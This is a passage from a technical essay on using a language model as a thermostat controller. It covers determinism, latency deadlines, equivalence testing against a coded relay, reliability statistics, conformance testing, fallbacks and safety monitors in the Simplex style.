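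The heater is a simple example of why random sampling can help in testing. Suppose the correct command is 0, and the model gives "0" a probability of 0.55 and "1" a probability of 0.45. Greedy decoding produces the correct command every time, so a tester who records only commands sees a perfect score. In a hundred random samples, about 45 would be wrong, which would show the tester that the preference is weak and that a software update could reverse it.

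But an evaluator can find this out without random sampling. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating a model's exposure to rounding from the token probabilities of a single run, which would show the 0.55 immediately. A tester can also give a deterministic model a thousand differently worded prompts. An evaluator can therefore get most of the information Joshi and colleagues want while keeping the controller deterministic.

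Test results are also more conclusive if the controller is a fixed function, one that always maps the same input to the same output. Only the reading and the last command vary in the thermostat's prompt. If the sensor reports tenths of a degree from 0 to 200 °C, there are 2,001 possible readings and two possible last commands, so an engineer could test all 4,002 prompts. The results for a fixed function hold for as long as the model, software, hardware and template stay the same, but if the answers vary, even a complete test gives only an estimate of how often the command for each prompt will be wrong.

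Joshi and colleagues concede that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging, audits and checking that an update hasn't broken anything. They distinguish it from semantic stability, in which the wording may vary as long as the meaning stays the same. That distinction is useful for an assistant that writes paragraphs, but for the thermostat the two are the same, because a heater command of 0 can't be reworded.

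### When an answer arrives late

A loop can give different commands for the same reading even if the model always gives the same answer. Suppose the oven is at 160 °C with the heater on, and the software keeps the last command if no answer arrives in time. An answer of 0 turns the heater off if it arrives in time, but leaves it on if it arrives late. Fixing the random seed doesn't control timeouts, retries and fallbacks, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) classes as a source of variation outside the model's choice of tokens.

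Latency is the time between a request and its answer, and the deadline is the latest moment at which an answer is still useful. The plant determines the deadline. If the heater in the example oven switches off n steps after the temperature reaches exactly 160 °C, the temperature peaks at 200 − 40 × 0.98ⁿ °C. If the heater switches on n steps after the oven cools to exactly 140 °C, the temperature falls to 140 × 0.98ⁿ °C.

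| Steps late | Peak after switching off late (°C) | Low point after switching on late (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.0 | 140.0 |
| 1 | 160.8 | 137.2 |
| 5 | 163.8 | 126.5 |
| 10 | 167.3 | 114.4 |

A late command does much more harm at the bottom of the cycle, because this oven cools faster than it heats in that range. A designer would check the peaks for fire risk, but would probably start with the low points if the main worry were spoiled loads.

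These formulas can convert a safety limit into a deadline. Suppose the oven must never exceed 170 °C. The first reading at or above 160 °C can be as high as 160.8 °C. From there, 13 more heated steps bring the oven to 169.9 °C, and a 14th brings it to 170.5 °C. The heater must therefore be off after at most 13 more steps. If a step lasts ten seconds, the model has a little over two minutes to turn it off, which is ample time.

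### Average speed and worst-case speed

A deadline applies to even the slowest answer, so average latency is a poor measure of whether a controller will meet it. The thermostat experiment's protocol called for the mean and the 95th percentile of the model's answer times. In a run of 1,000 steps, about 50 answers would take longer than the 95th percentile, and some could take much longer.

Engineers of time-critical software instead look for the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on a given processor whatever its input. This is easy to bound for a coded relay, because the program makes two comparisons and copies a digit. A language model's execution time depends most on the number of tokens, and a model that reasons in writing may produce 50 on one step and 5,000 on the next. The thermostat's one-token limit keeps the amount of calculation nearly the same at every step,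 which may be a stronger argument for the limit than the tidier output.

Retries undo some of this, because with the recommended limit of two or three, the system may have to wait for three or four complete answers before the fallback takes over. *ThermoLLM* (2026) uses a language model to choose heating and cooling targets for five building zones every 15 minutes. If an answer is invalid or the request fails, a rule-based controller takes over immediately, without a retry.

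A conventional model running locally has to read all its parameters from memory to produce even one token, so the reading time gives a rough minimum for its latency. Cooper and colleagues list 15.94 GiB, or about 17 billion bytes, for a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters. If a desktop computer's memory delivers 50 billion bytes per second, an assumed but ordinary figure, reading the parameters takes about 0.34 seconds. Processing the prompt adds to this.

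Compressing the parameters from 16 bits each to 4 would cut the reading time to less than 0.1 seconds. But the compressed model computes a different function, so it needs its own tests. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably tell a model compressed in this way from the original within 300 tokens of output.

Heat can also slow a model down. *ThermE* (2026) and *EnerInfer* (2026) describe software that keeps a small computer within its temperature limit while it runs a language model. *ThermE* adjusts the speeds of the processors and memory and the number of tokens scheduled at once, while *EnerInfer* adjusts the speeds of the AI chip and memory. Lower speeds keep the computer cooler but make the same calculation take longer. A controller in a cabinet beside an oven might therefore answer most slowly when the oven is hottest, and latency tests in a cool laboratory would not show this delay.

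### Delays, lost calls and faster plants

Control engineers already know how to analyse loops that run over unreliable networks, and Du and Chan propose using the same methods for language models. They treat latency as a delay between sensor and actuator, and a failed or timed-out call as a lost packet, after which the system keeps using the last value. Because a model outputs tokens, its numbers come from a fixed set, and they treat this restriction like rounding in a digital signal. Unlike a lost answer, a false one takes effect, and they model it as a disturbance of limited size.

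The comparison is useful, but it comes from work on a model that adjusts another controller's settings. In that design, a lost call leaves the old thresholds in force and the relay continues to switch. Under a language policy, a lost call leaves the heater in its last state. If every call fails while the heater is on, the oven heats toward 200 °C, just as it does when the sensor stops reporting.

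The chance of 14 calls failing in a row depends on whether failures are independent or come in runs. Du and Chan mention models of both kinds. If each call failed independently 1% of the time, the chance of any particular 14 consecutive calls all failing would be 1 in 10²⁸, which an engineer could ignore. But a crashed program or a broken connection makes every call fail until somebody repairs it, so a calculation that assumes independence would miss the failures that overheat the oven.

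The oven is forgiving because each late step adds a little less heat than the one before. An inverted pendulum, a weight balanced on top of a rod, behaves in the opposite way. For a weight on a light rod of length L, a small tilt θ accelerates at (g / L) × θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The further it tilts, the faster it falls, and once the fall is under way the tilt grows in proportion to

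e^(√(g / L) × t)

For a rod of 0.5 m, √(9.81 / 0.5) is about 4.43 per second, so the tilt doubles every 0.16 seconds and grows about 84-fold in one second, from 0.1° to 8.4°, for example. If the pendulum starts from rest, the tilt grows about 42-fold in the first second.

The desktop computer needs 0.34 seconds just to read the model's parameters, and in that time a growing tilt would increase about 4.5-fold. If each answer took 34 seconds, as in Vyas and Mercangöz's heater experiment, the pendulum would fall before the first command arrived. A faster computer could reduce the delay, but most ways of making a model's answers more reliable, including written reasoning, voting and batch-invariant kernels, take extra time. An oven with ten-second steps leaves enough time for them, but the pendulum does not.

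## Testing equivalence with a conventional controller

Suppose the model always responds in time and gives the same command whenever it receives the same prompt. An engineer who wants to replace the coded relay with the language policy must still show that the two are equivalent. "Equivalent" can mean several things, and one run in which both controllers gave the same commands, as in the thermostat experiment, supports only the weakest meaning.

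### Four claims

Let x stand for everything a controller knows at one step, which for the oven is the reading and the last command. L(x) is the language policy's command for x, and B(x) is the coded baseline's. In roughly rising order of strength, an engineer could claim:

- Pointwise agreement on visited states: in a run of K steps, the controllers chose the same command on a share A of the steps, where A = (number of steps k with L(xₖ) = B(xₖ)) / K.
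- Statistical agreement: for an x drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as the readings of a normal month, the chance that L(x) ≠ B(x) is below some figure p, at a stated level of confidence.
- Closed-loop equivalence: when each controller runs its own copy of the oven, the two ovens' behaviour stays within a stated tolerance.
- Identity: L(x) = B(x) for every possible x.

Identity implies the other three, as long as both loops start in the same state and the commands arrive at the same times. The order is only rough because statistical agreement and closed-loop equivalence don't imply each other. If a model gave wrong answers only above 170 °C, its oven would behave the same as the relay's, since neither oven gets that hot, but the model would do badly on a distribution that included such readings. A single disagreement can also make two loops diverge permanently, even if such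 disagreements are rare.

### One wrong command

In the earlier example, the model wrongly outputs "off" at 150.98 °C, at step 10 of a run that starts at 140 °C with the heater on. This is the model's only mistake, and the heater stays off until the oven has cooled below 140 °C. Meanwhile, a coded relay controls an identical oven without the error.

| Step | Language policy's oven (°C) | Heater | Relay's oven (°C) | Heater |
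|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150.98 | off (wrong) | 150.98 | on |
| 14 | 139.26 | on | 154.78 | on |
| 21 | 147.27 | on | 160.74 | off |
| 28 | 154.22 | on | 139.55 | on |
| 35 | 160.26 | off | 147.52 | on |
| 42 | 139.12 | on | 154.44 | on |

The relay turns its heater on at steps 28, 56, 84 and so on, while the language policy turns its heater on at steps 14, 42 and 70. The two ovens remain half a cycle apart for the rest of the run.

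The agreement figure depends on which oven supplies the readings. If the engineer feeds the relay the inputs from the language policy's run, the relay also outputs 0 at steps 11, 12 and 13, because the previous command in those inputs is 0. The controllers then differ only at step 10, and agreement over 1,000 steps is 99.9%. If each controller runs its own oven, their commands match on only 506 of the 1,000 steps.

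For a different fault, the test that uses inputs from the relay's oven gives the misleading score. A controller that only repeats the last command scores about 93% on that test. When it runs its own oven from the same start, it matches the relay on only the first 21 of 1,000 steps, or 2.1%.

Whether being half a cycle out matters depends on what the oven is for. Both ovens stay between about 139 and 161 °C, so the load may be equally well cooked. But the timing would matter to a factory that staggers its ovens so that they don't all draw power at once.

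### Why small errors can grow in a loop

This problem is well known in imitation learning, where a program learns to control something from an expert's recorded commands. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that later observations depend on earlier actions, which breaks the usual statistical assumption of independent samples. A low error rate on the expert's recorded steps may therefore not carry over to steps the learner reaches through its own actions.

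*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates an earlier bound by Ross and Bagnell on an imitation learner's loss. If the learner errs with probability ε at each step of a run of H steps, its loss is at most proportional to the smaller of H and εH². The H² arises when the learner never recovers from its first error. It makes that error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and then loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. With an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, such a learner loses 368 steps on average, whereas one that recovers immediately loses one.

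After the wrong command, the oven's temperature stays within the normal range, but its schedule never recovers. The gap between the two ovens' temperatures would shrink by 2% per step if both received the same commands, but it persists because the relay's memory keeps their commands different.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains a standard remedy in robot learning, which is to let the learner act and then ask the expert for the correct action in the states the learner reached. The equivalent test scores agreement on the language policy's own run. This test would expose the controller that only repeats its last command, but it gives the 99.9% agreement in the example above.

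A heater with continuously variable power would be harder to test. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some control problems, a smooth, deterministic imitator must do worse in use than on the expert's recorded runs, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even when the plant damps out disturbances by itself. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. In a simulation they designed to be difficult, sending no command eventually worked better than every learned policy.

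Their theorem covers imitators that learn only from an expert's runs without knowing how the plant works, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that reads a rule. But measuring such a model raises a similar problem. A power setting of 0.48 doesn't match the baseline's 0.50, so the engineer has to report an average difference instead of a share of matching steps. A small average difference on the baseline's run is weak evidence of how the model will behave when it controls the plant itself.

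### How close two runs have to be

Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a definition that makes a claim of closed-loop equivalence precise. Their team, from Arizona State University and Toyota, wanted to compare a model of a control system with its implementation, which never match perfectly. They allow a tolerance τ in time and a tolerance ε in value. Two runs y and y′ of length T are (τ, ε)-close if

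- for every time t ≤ T in run y, there is a time s in run y′ with |t − s| < τ and |y(t) − y′(s)| < ε, and
- the same holds with y and y′ exchanged.

Two systems are close if this is true for every starting condition and every input they might receive. For the oven, the inputs could include disturbances such as someone opening the door.

The two tolerances trade off against each other. For the runs in the table above, the smallest temperature tolerance that works is:

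| Readings may be apart by up to | Temperature tolerance needed |
|---|---|
| 0 steps | about 15.5 °C |
| 4 steps | about 11.7 °C |
| 14 steps | less than 1 °C |

Calling the loops "equivalent" therefore means very little unless the report gives both the time and temperature tolerances. The full definition also requires that the readings being compared follow the same number of switches. The language policy ended its first spell of heating about 10 °C too early, so under the full definition the runs would need a temperature tolerance of about 10 °C, however large the time tolerance.

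A tolerance can also be too strict. Suppose two ovens run the same relay code, but one starts at 140 °C and the other at 154.4 °C, both with the heater on. They settle into cycles that are half a period apart, so a step-by-step comparison would reject them even though their controllers are identical. The engineer has to start both loops in the same state and, because real ovens never behave exactly alike, allow for small differences in timing when testing on them.

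The same pair of starting points helps show which guarantees still hold after the wrong command. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of conformance by the properties that carry over from one system to another. Reachset conformance requires that the reference system could have reached each output of the new system by the same step. If the reference can never reach 165 °C, neither can the new system. Trace conformance is stronger because the reference must be able to produce the whole sequence of outputs, so properties about the order of events also carry over.

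The language policy's temperatures match those of a relay that started at 140 °C up to step 10, and those of a relay that started at about 154.4 °C from step 10 on. If the relay is allowed either start, the run meets the reachset condition, and the guarantee that the oven stays below 165 °C still holds. But no single relay run matches the whole sequence. Under a relay, an oven that has started to warm keeps warming until it reaches 160 °C, whereas under the language policy it began to cool at 151 °C.

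An engineer may care only about a few such properties. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) defines conformance relative to a particular task, so two systems can conform even if their paths look completely different. For an oven whose only requirement is a temperature limit, this seems more sensible than comparing every switch of the relay. However, Abbas and colleagues argue for comparing the whole run because nobody writes down everything a system should do. An oven that switched its heater at every step might stay within its temperature limit and still wear out its relay.

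To test for closeness, Abbas and colleagues search for a counterexample. Software varies the starting conditions and inputs, runs both systems and moves toward cases where the outputs differ most. A counterexample proves that the systems are not close enough, and the engineer can use it to find the fault. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the chance of missing an existing counterexample is guaranteed only to approach zero as the search continues, and any real search has to stop. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) similarly acknowledges that a finite number of samples can confirm conformance only for those samples.

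### What 1,000 correct commands show

A clean run doesn't show that the error rate is zero. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the chance of at least one failure in n inputs, when each input independently causes a failure with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of a clean run is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that the run leaves plausible, set this to 5% and solve for p:

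p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 1,000 error-free steps, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 0.3%, meaning that at any higher rate, fewer than one such run in twenty would be error-free. An oven that receives one command a minute receives 1,440 a day, so an error-free run of 1,000 steps is compatible with about four wrong commands a day. To claim at most one wrong command a year with the same confidence, the engineer would need about 1.6 million independent, error-free steps.

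Steps in a control loop are not independent. Once the illustrative oven has settled into its 28-step cycle, a sensor that reports tenths of a degree gives the model the same 28 prompts every cycle. If the model always answers a given prompt the same way, 1,000 steps amount to only 28 tests, each repeated about 36 times. Even if those 28 tests were independent draws, they would bound the error rate at only about 10%.

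The test would be complete if the oven never left that cycle, because the model would only ever receive those 28 prompts. But a heavier load that warms more slowly, a power cut or an open door would produce readings outside the cycle, and the run provides no evidence of how the model would respond to them.

A claim of statistical agreement has to state the distribution of test inputs behind it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that the same software can be far more reliable for one user than for another. They also warn that engineers can't assume continuity in software. A beam that holds 10 tonnes will hold 9, but a digital system that answers correctly at 159.9 and 160.1 °C may fail at 160.0.

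Suppose the model's only flaw is that it answers 1 at 160.0 °C when the last command was 1. A test that draws 1,000 prompts at random, with replacement, from the 4,002 possible (2,001 readings with two last commands each) misses the flaw about 78% of the time. In use, the flaw might appear in every cycle or not for months, depending on which readings the load produces.

### Very low failure rates

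Safety engineers usually state their targets as failures per hour. If failures occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5% gives t ≈ 3/λ. To support a rate of one failure per million hours with 95% confidence, an engineer needs about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years.

Some targets are much lower still. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, one critical system would still have roughly a one-in-ten chance of causing such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. Butler and Finelli consider a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. They calculate that testing until a single failure occurred would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years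 with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same difficulty by another route. They assume an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, who has seen t₀ hours without a failure. The probability of another t hours without one is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, an observer should give even odds of another 1,000 failure-free hours and about a 9% chance of another 10,000. If the observer needs even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000, nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence other than the test.

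A good record with earlier systems adds less confidence in a new one than people tend to think. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, and the observer again starts with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next attempt succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A team that had built nine successful language policies could claim about a 91% chance of success for the tenth. The formula applies only if the tenth is like the other nine, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good measure of similarity for software.

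This problem is smaller for a slow oven, because the tester doesn't have to wait for the oven. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a system with long gaps between inputs can be tested much faster than real time. At one reading a minute, one failure per million hours is one per 60 million commands, so the engineer needs about 180 million prompts answered without error. A desktop computer that takes 0.34 seconds per answer, the rough minimum for an 8-billion-parameter model, would need just under two years. A hundred such computers would need about a week.

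They don't think this helps much in general, because slower systems usually take longer to compute each answer, and somebody also has to check whether each answer is correct. For the oven, the coded relay does that check in microseconds. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. He argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case, and that it helps to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A slow plant with a coded baseline looks like another favourable case.

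### Testing every prompt

An engineer who can test every possible prompt does not need statistics. At 0.34 seconds per answer, all 4,002 prompts take about 23 minutes. If every answer matches the relay's, the two controllers behave identically for as long as the set-up stays fixed. This is a much stronger result than 180 million random prompts could establish, and it requires much less testing.

It doesn't last as the prompt grows:

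| Sensors in the prompt | Possible prompts | Time at 0.34 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,002 | 23 minutes |
| 2 | about 8 million | 32 days |
| 3 | about 16 billion | 173 years |

An earlier reading from the same sensor lets the rule respond to how fast the oven is warming, but it multiplies the number of prompts just as a second sensor does.

A coded relay needs far fewer tests. An engineer can see in the code that the program only compares the reading with two thresholds, so readings of 145 and 155 °C must give the same result. Nothing comparable is visible in a language model's parameters. The engineer can't assume that the model treats all readings between the thresholds alike, because that is part of what the test is supposed to establish.

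Even if the two controllers behave identically, this shows only that the language policy is as good as the relay. If the designer set the upper threshold at 160 °C when it should have been 150 °C, both controllers will overheat the load. Writing the two versions separately does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. A relay and a prompt written from the same specification are at least as likely to share its mistakes.

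### Hidden memory

The complete test assumes that the command depends only on the prompt. If the system carries state over from one step to the next, the same prompt can produce different commands at different times, so the engineer has to test sequences of readings.

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s using finite-state machines, which are abstract machines with a finite number of states. Each input produces an output and may change the state. The relay is such a machine with two states, one for each possible last command. A tester who can't look inside the machine sends it sequences of inputs and compares the outputs with those in the specification. A test suite is complete if only a machine equivalent to the specification can pass it.

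*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that no finite test suite is complete without further assumptions. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine can behave correctly for N inputs and fail on the next. For example, a controller whose prompt template inserts the date could pass every test and then fail when the date changes at midnight.

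Testers therefore state a fault domain, a set of machines that they assume includes the one under test. This is usually the set of machines with at most a given number of states. The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow found independently, then builds a complete test suite for that domain. The suite brings the machine into each known state, applies each input, and then applies further inputs that reveal which state the machine has reached.

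For the relay, suppose the machine starts with the heater off and group the readings as low (140 or less), middle, and high (160 or more). A middle reading reveals the state, because the correct output repeats the last command. If the machine has no more than two states, five short sequences are enough:

- low, low, middle
- low, middle, middle
- low, high, middle
- middle, middle
- high, middle

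These 13 readings prove equivalence if the machine stays within the limit on states and treats all readings in a group alike. Without the grouping, each of the 2,001 readings is a separate input, and the method needs 2 × 2,001 = 4,002 sequences. With h hidden extra states, it needs about 2 × 2,001ʰ⁺¹ sequences, so one extra state raises the number to about 8 million. One extra on/off memory in the software could double the relay's two states to four, raising the number to about 16 billion.

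Vaandrager and Melse consider it unrealistic to assume only a few extra states when nobody can see inside the machine. They assume instead that every state can be reached by one of the known starting sequences followed by a few arbitrary inputs. This allows for exponentially more hidden states, and they prove that two established families of test suites, including the W-method, already cover it. Three other well-known methods don't always cover it. The new assumption can also exclude machines that the old one allows. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), which proves the W-method complete in a more general setting, gives a four-state example where a fault domain of this kind leaves out some machines with four states or fewer.

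For the oven, this would cover a fault that appears within a few readings of an ordinary start. It wouldn't cover the change of date, or a program that slowly runs out of memory and fails after 100,000 calls. The thermostat's design helps because it puts the last command in the prompt and starts afresh at each step. The engineer can inspect the ordinary software around the model for anything else that carries over between steps.

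These methods also assume a deterministic machine. If its answers vary, passing a test once doesn't guarantee passing it again, so the claim has to be about probabilities. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a statistical way to check such claims with stated confidence levels, but this again requires many samples.

### The lookup table

The complete test of the one-sensor oven gives the engineer a list of all 4,002 prompts and the model's command for each. A small program could look up each reading in this list and send the stored command. It would send the same commands as the tested model, without rounding differences or late answers. At one bit per command, the list takes about 500 bytes, compared with about 17 billion bytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. Lookup tables are common in engineering, and the engine controller that Abbas and colleagues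 used as their main example contains them.

If the engineer has tested every prompt, the table can replace the model. Otherwise, equivalence remains unproved for the untested prompts. In both cases the coded relay already exists, because the engineer needed it to check the model's answers.

The best argument for using the model instead of a lookup table is that its rules are easy to edit. An operator who can't program can change 160 to 155 in an English sentence, and the controller follows the new rule from the next step. To make the same change in a lookup table, someone would have to identify and change 50 of the 4,002 entries.

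But an edited prompt is a new controller. Littlewood and Strigini write that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Changing a number in a prompt is no safer in principle, since it changes every prompt the model receives. Retesting takes 23 minutes for the one-sensor oven, which is tolerable, but 32 days for two sensors on the same computer, which would cancel the advantage of quick edits. The tester also needs the correct answers for the new rule, so somebody has to change the threshold in the coded relay too, which means changing one number in one line.

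A designer could test a range of edits in advance. If operators may set the lower threshold to any whole degree from 130 to 149 and the upper to any from 151 to 170, there are 400 versions of the rule and about 1.6 million prompts. The desktop computer would run them all in a little over six days, and operators could then switch between approved versions. But a coded relay could also offer two settings with 20 values each. The approved versions can't include free-form requests such as "less sensitive", which are what make language attractive.

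An operator could also use the model only when the rule changes. After each edit, the model would answer all 4,002 prompts, and the operator would review the answers on a chart showing where the heater turns on and off. The table of answers would then run the oven. The operator would still write the rule in English, but the model would no longer be in the control loop, so this is a form of code generation in which the program is a table. For an oven with one sensor, it seems clearly better than asking the model again every minute.

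The equivalence test stops working when there are too many inputs to list, as when the model also reads an operator's notes about the load. In that case, a language model might do something that a relay can't. But if nobody can write a coded baseline for a rule that uses those notes, the engineer has no B(x) to compare with and can't state any of the four claims.

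## Output checks, fallback controllers and safety monitors

Even if engineers can't show that a language policy always gives the right command, they can limit the harm from a wrong one by placing ordinary software between the model and the heater. In the thermostat experiment, that software was an output check, then retries, then a fallback controller. All three respond to the form of the model's answer, whereas a safety monitor responds to the state of the oven and can turn the heater off regardless of the answer.

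### What a 0-or-1 check accepts

Suppose the oven is at 160 °C with the heater on, so the correct command is 0.

| Model's answer | Output check | Command that reaches the heater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | accepts | 0 |
| 1 | accepts | 1 (wrong) |
| The | rejects | 0, from the fallback, if the retries fail too |
| 0 with a space in front | rejects, unless the software removes the space | 0, from the fallback, if the retries fail too |

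The format check accepts any command in the right form, even a wrong one, and rejects everything else, which can include a correct answer with a stray space. A program that chose between valid commands by tossing a coin would always pass. A controller can therefore give 100% valid answers and still be useless, because that percentage measures only formatting.

A check could also test the content of the answer. To reject every wrong command for this oven, it would have to compute the right one using the relay rule, and the software could then send that command without using the model. A simpler check, which only blocks heating when the oven is already too hot, needs just one comparison with a temperature limit, and it can stop the dangerous commands even though it will miss most of the wrong ones.

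### Retries can make things worse

After a rejection, the thermostat's software sends the same prompt again, which only uses up time if greedy decoding is perfectly repeatable.

If the answers do vary, retries can let more wrong commands through. Suppose that on each attempt the model gives the right command with probability 0.78, the wrong one with probability w = 0.02 and a malformed answer with probability m = 0.20, and that attempts are independent. With no retries, the fallback handles the malformed answers and the heater gets a wrong command on 2% of steps. With two retries, the figure is

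w × (1 + m + m²) = 0.02 × 1.24, or about 2.5%

The small increase comes from replacing a relay command, which always follows the rule, with another attempt by the model. Retries make more sense when the fallback is worse than the model, for example when it only turns the heater off.

The effect is much larger when the check itself makes mistakes. A designer might have a second language model judge whether each command is safe. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that wrongly accepts an unsafe proposal with probability α. If every proposal is unsafe and the check's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one of k proposals is

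1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α = 0.05, this probability is 14% for a first answer and two retries, 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The risk can increase this way even without an attacker. Wan and colleagues claim that an error rate measured on single proposals no longer describes a system that keeps trying. They don't claim that retries always raise the risk, because the increase disappears if the check makes the same error on every attempt.

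The proposed remedy is to compute the set of acceptable commands from the sensor data, without using the model's proposal. For the oven, the set could be {0, 1} below some temperature and {0} above it. Repeated proposals from the model then cannot change which commands the software accepts.

### The relay inside the language policy

The thermostat falls back on the coded relay. The stated reason is continuity of control, since the loop then has a defined command at every step, even if the model never gives a valid answer.

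The obvious alternatives to the relay are worse for this oven. Holding the last command would keep the heater on through a long outage. Turning the heater off is safe, but a single rejected answer at 151 °C would stop the heating until the oven had cooled to 140 °C, just as one wrong 0 from the model does. The relay avoids both problems, but someone has to program the rule that the English text was meant to replace.

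A good fallback can also make the language model look better in the results than it is. *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control* (Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues) simulated a house in which four controllers, each trained by trial and error, proposed a heat pump command every five minutes. A language model either picked one proposal or blended two. After one failed retry, the software used the controller trained with a method called PPO, which performed best of the four on its own.

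When Llama 3.1 8B did the blending, its average score was 206.4, compared with 221.4 for PPO alone, so every step the fallback took over went to the better controller. At the worst sampling settings tested, the fallback took over on 9.31% of steps.

At another setting, Demirel and colleagues report no invalid answers but a fallback on 8.47% of steps. By the paper's definition, the fallback acts only when both attempts fail, so the two figures seem to conflict. The software may also have rejected well-formed answers that broke another rule in the prompt, such as the requirement that a blend's weights add up to 1. If so, the count of invalid answers greatly understated how often the model failed. A report on a guarded loop should give the share of steps on which each part supplied the command, with a separate score for the steps the model controlled.

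### A monitor for the oven

Suppose the oven must never exceed 180 °C, and the model outputs 1 at every step from 160 °C onwards. The output check accepts each output, so the fallback never acts. The temperature after n steps is 200 − 40 × 0.98ⁿ, which is 179.9 °C after 34 steps and exceeds the limit on the 35th.

Now add a monitor as the last program before the heater. It has one rule, which is to send 0 if the reading is 170 °C or more and otherwise to pass on the command it receives. The hottest oven that the monitor still allows to heat is just under 170 °C, so after one more step the temperature is below

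0.98 × 170 + 4 = 170.6 °C

The monitor turns the heater off at 170 °C or above, and the oven cools. So an oven that starts below 170 °C never reaches 170.6 °C, whatever the model outputs.

If the reading is one step old, as in the thermostat experiment, the oven can heat for one extra step before the monitor reacts. It then stays below

0.98 × 170.6 + 4 = 171.188, or about 171.2 °C

These bounds hold regardless of what the model does, unlike the similar bound of 161.6 °C for the coded relay, which held for the language policy only if the model followed the rule.

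They require the oven to behave as its equation describes, the sensor to be accurate and the heater to turn off when the monitor sends 0. The gap between 170 and 180 °C allows for some error in the equation and the sensor. With a reading one step old, the oven still stays below 180 °C if the sensor reads 9 °C too low or if the heater is twice as strong as in the equation, but not if both happen. The equation also leaves out the heat stored in the heating element, which would keep warming a real oven after the power went off. An engineer would have to measure this effect before trusting the figure.

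If the heater's switch has stuck closed, the heater stays on even when the monitor outputs 0, so no margin helps. The usual protection is a second switch in series, which the monitor controls separately.

The threshold also has to be high enough that the monitor doesn't override a working controller. The coded relay with delayed readings takes the oven to at most 161.6 °C, so a monitor set at 170 °C would never interrupt it. A monitor set at 155 °C would override correct commands in every cycle, because the relay keeps heating until it gets a reading of 160 °C or more.

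The monitor keeps the oven from overheating but doesn't make it heat properly. If the model always outputs 0, the oven goes cold and the monitor never acts. If the model always outputs 1, the oven hovers between about 167 and 171 °C, which is safe but 20 degrees too hot for the load. The monitor also turns the heater off every six or seven steps, a form of the chattering that the two-threshold rule was supposed to prevent. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) mentions chattering as a drawback of safety filters, which correct commands as they pass through. The monitor would avoid this if it handed control to the relay after its first intervention, until a person reset the monitor.

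### Simplex and runtime assurance

Engineers let trusted programs overrule untrusted controllers long before language models existed. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described the Simplex architecture as a way to upgrade factory software safely while it runs. In one of the paper's examples, a plant never adopted an improvement that had worked in a pilot, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to change it had stopped production.

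*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a simple safe controller, a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. In a guarded language policy, the language model is the high-performance controller. "High-performance" is a poor description of the thermostat's model, which can at best match the relay. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The only feature the thermostat gains is a rule that people can edit in English.

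Sha and colleagues divide a plant's states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs) and hazardous states (all others). The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. For the oven with delayed readings, normal operation ends at 161.6 °C and mishaps begin above 180 °C, so the monitor has to act within a margin of about 18 °C.

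They also explain why a backup need not copy the main controller. Two programs are functionally redundant if they always give the same output for the same input, as the thermostat's relay and a flawless language policy would. They are analytically redundant if their outputs may differ but both meet the requirements. An oxygen mask is analytically redundant to an aircraft's pressurised cabin, because either can keep a passenger alive. A program that just turns the heater off is analytically redundant to the language policy with respect to the temperature limit. Nobody has to prove that the two programs are equivalent, which removes the hardest part of the testing problem.

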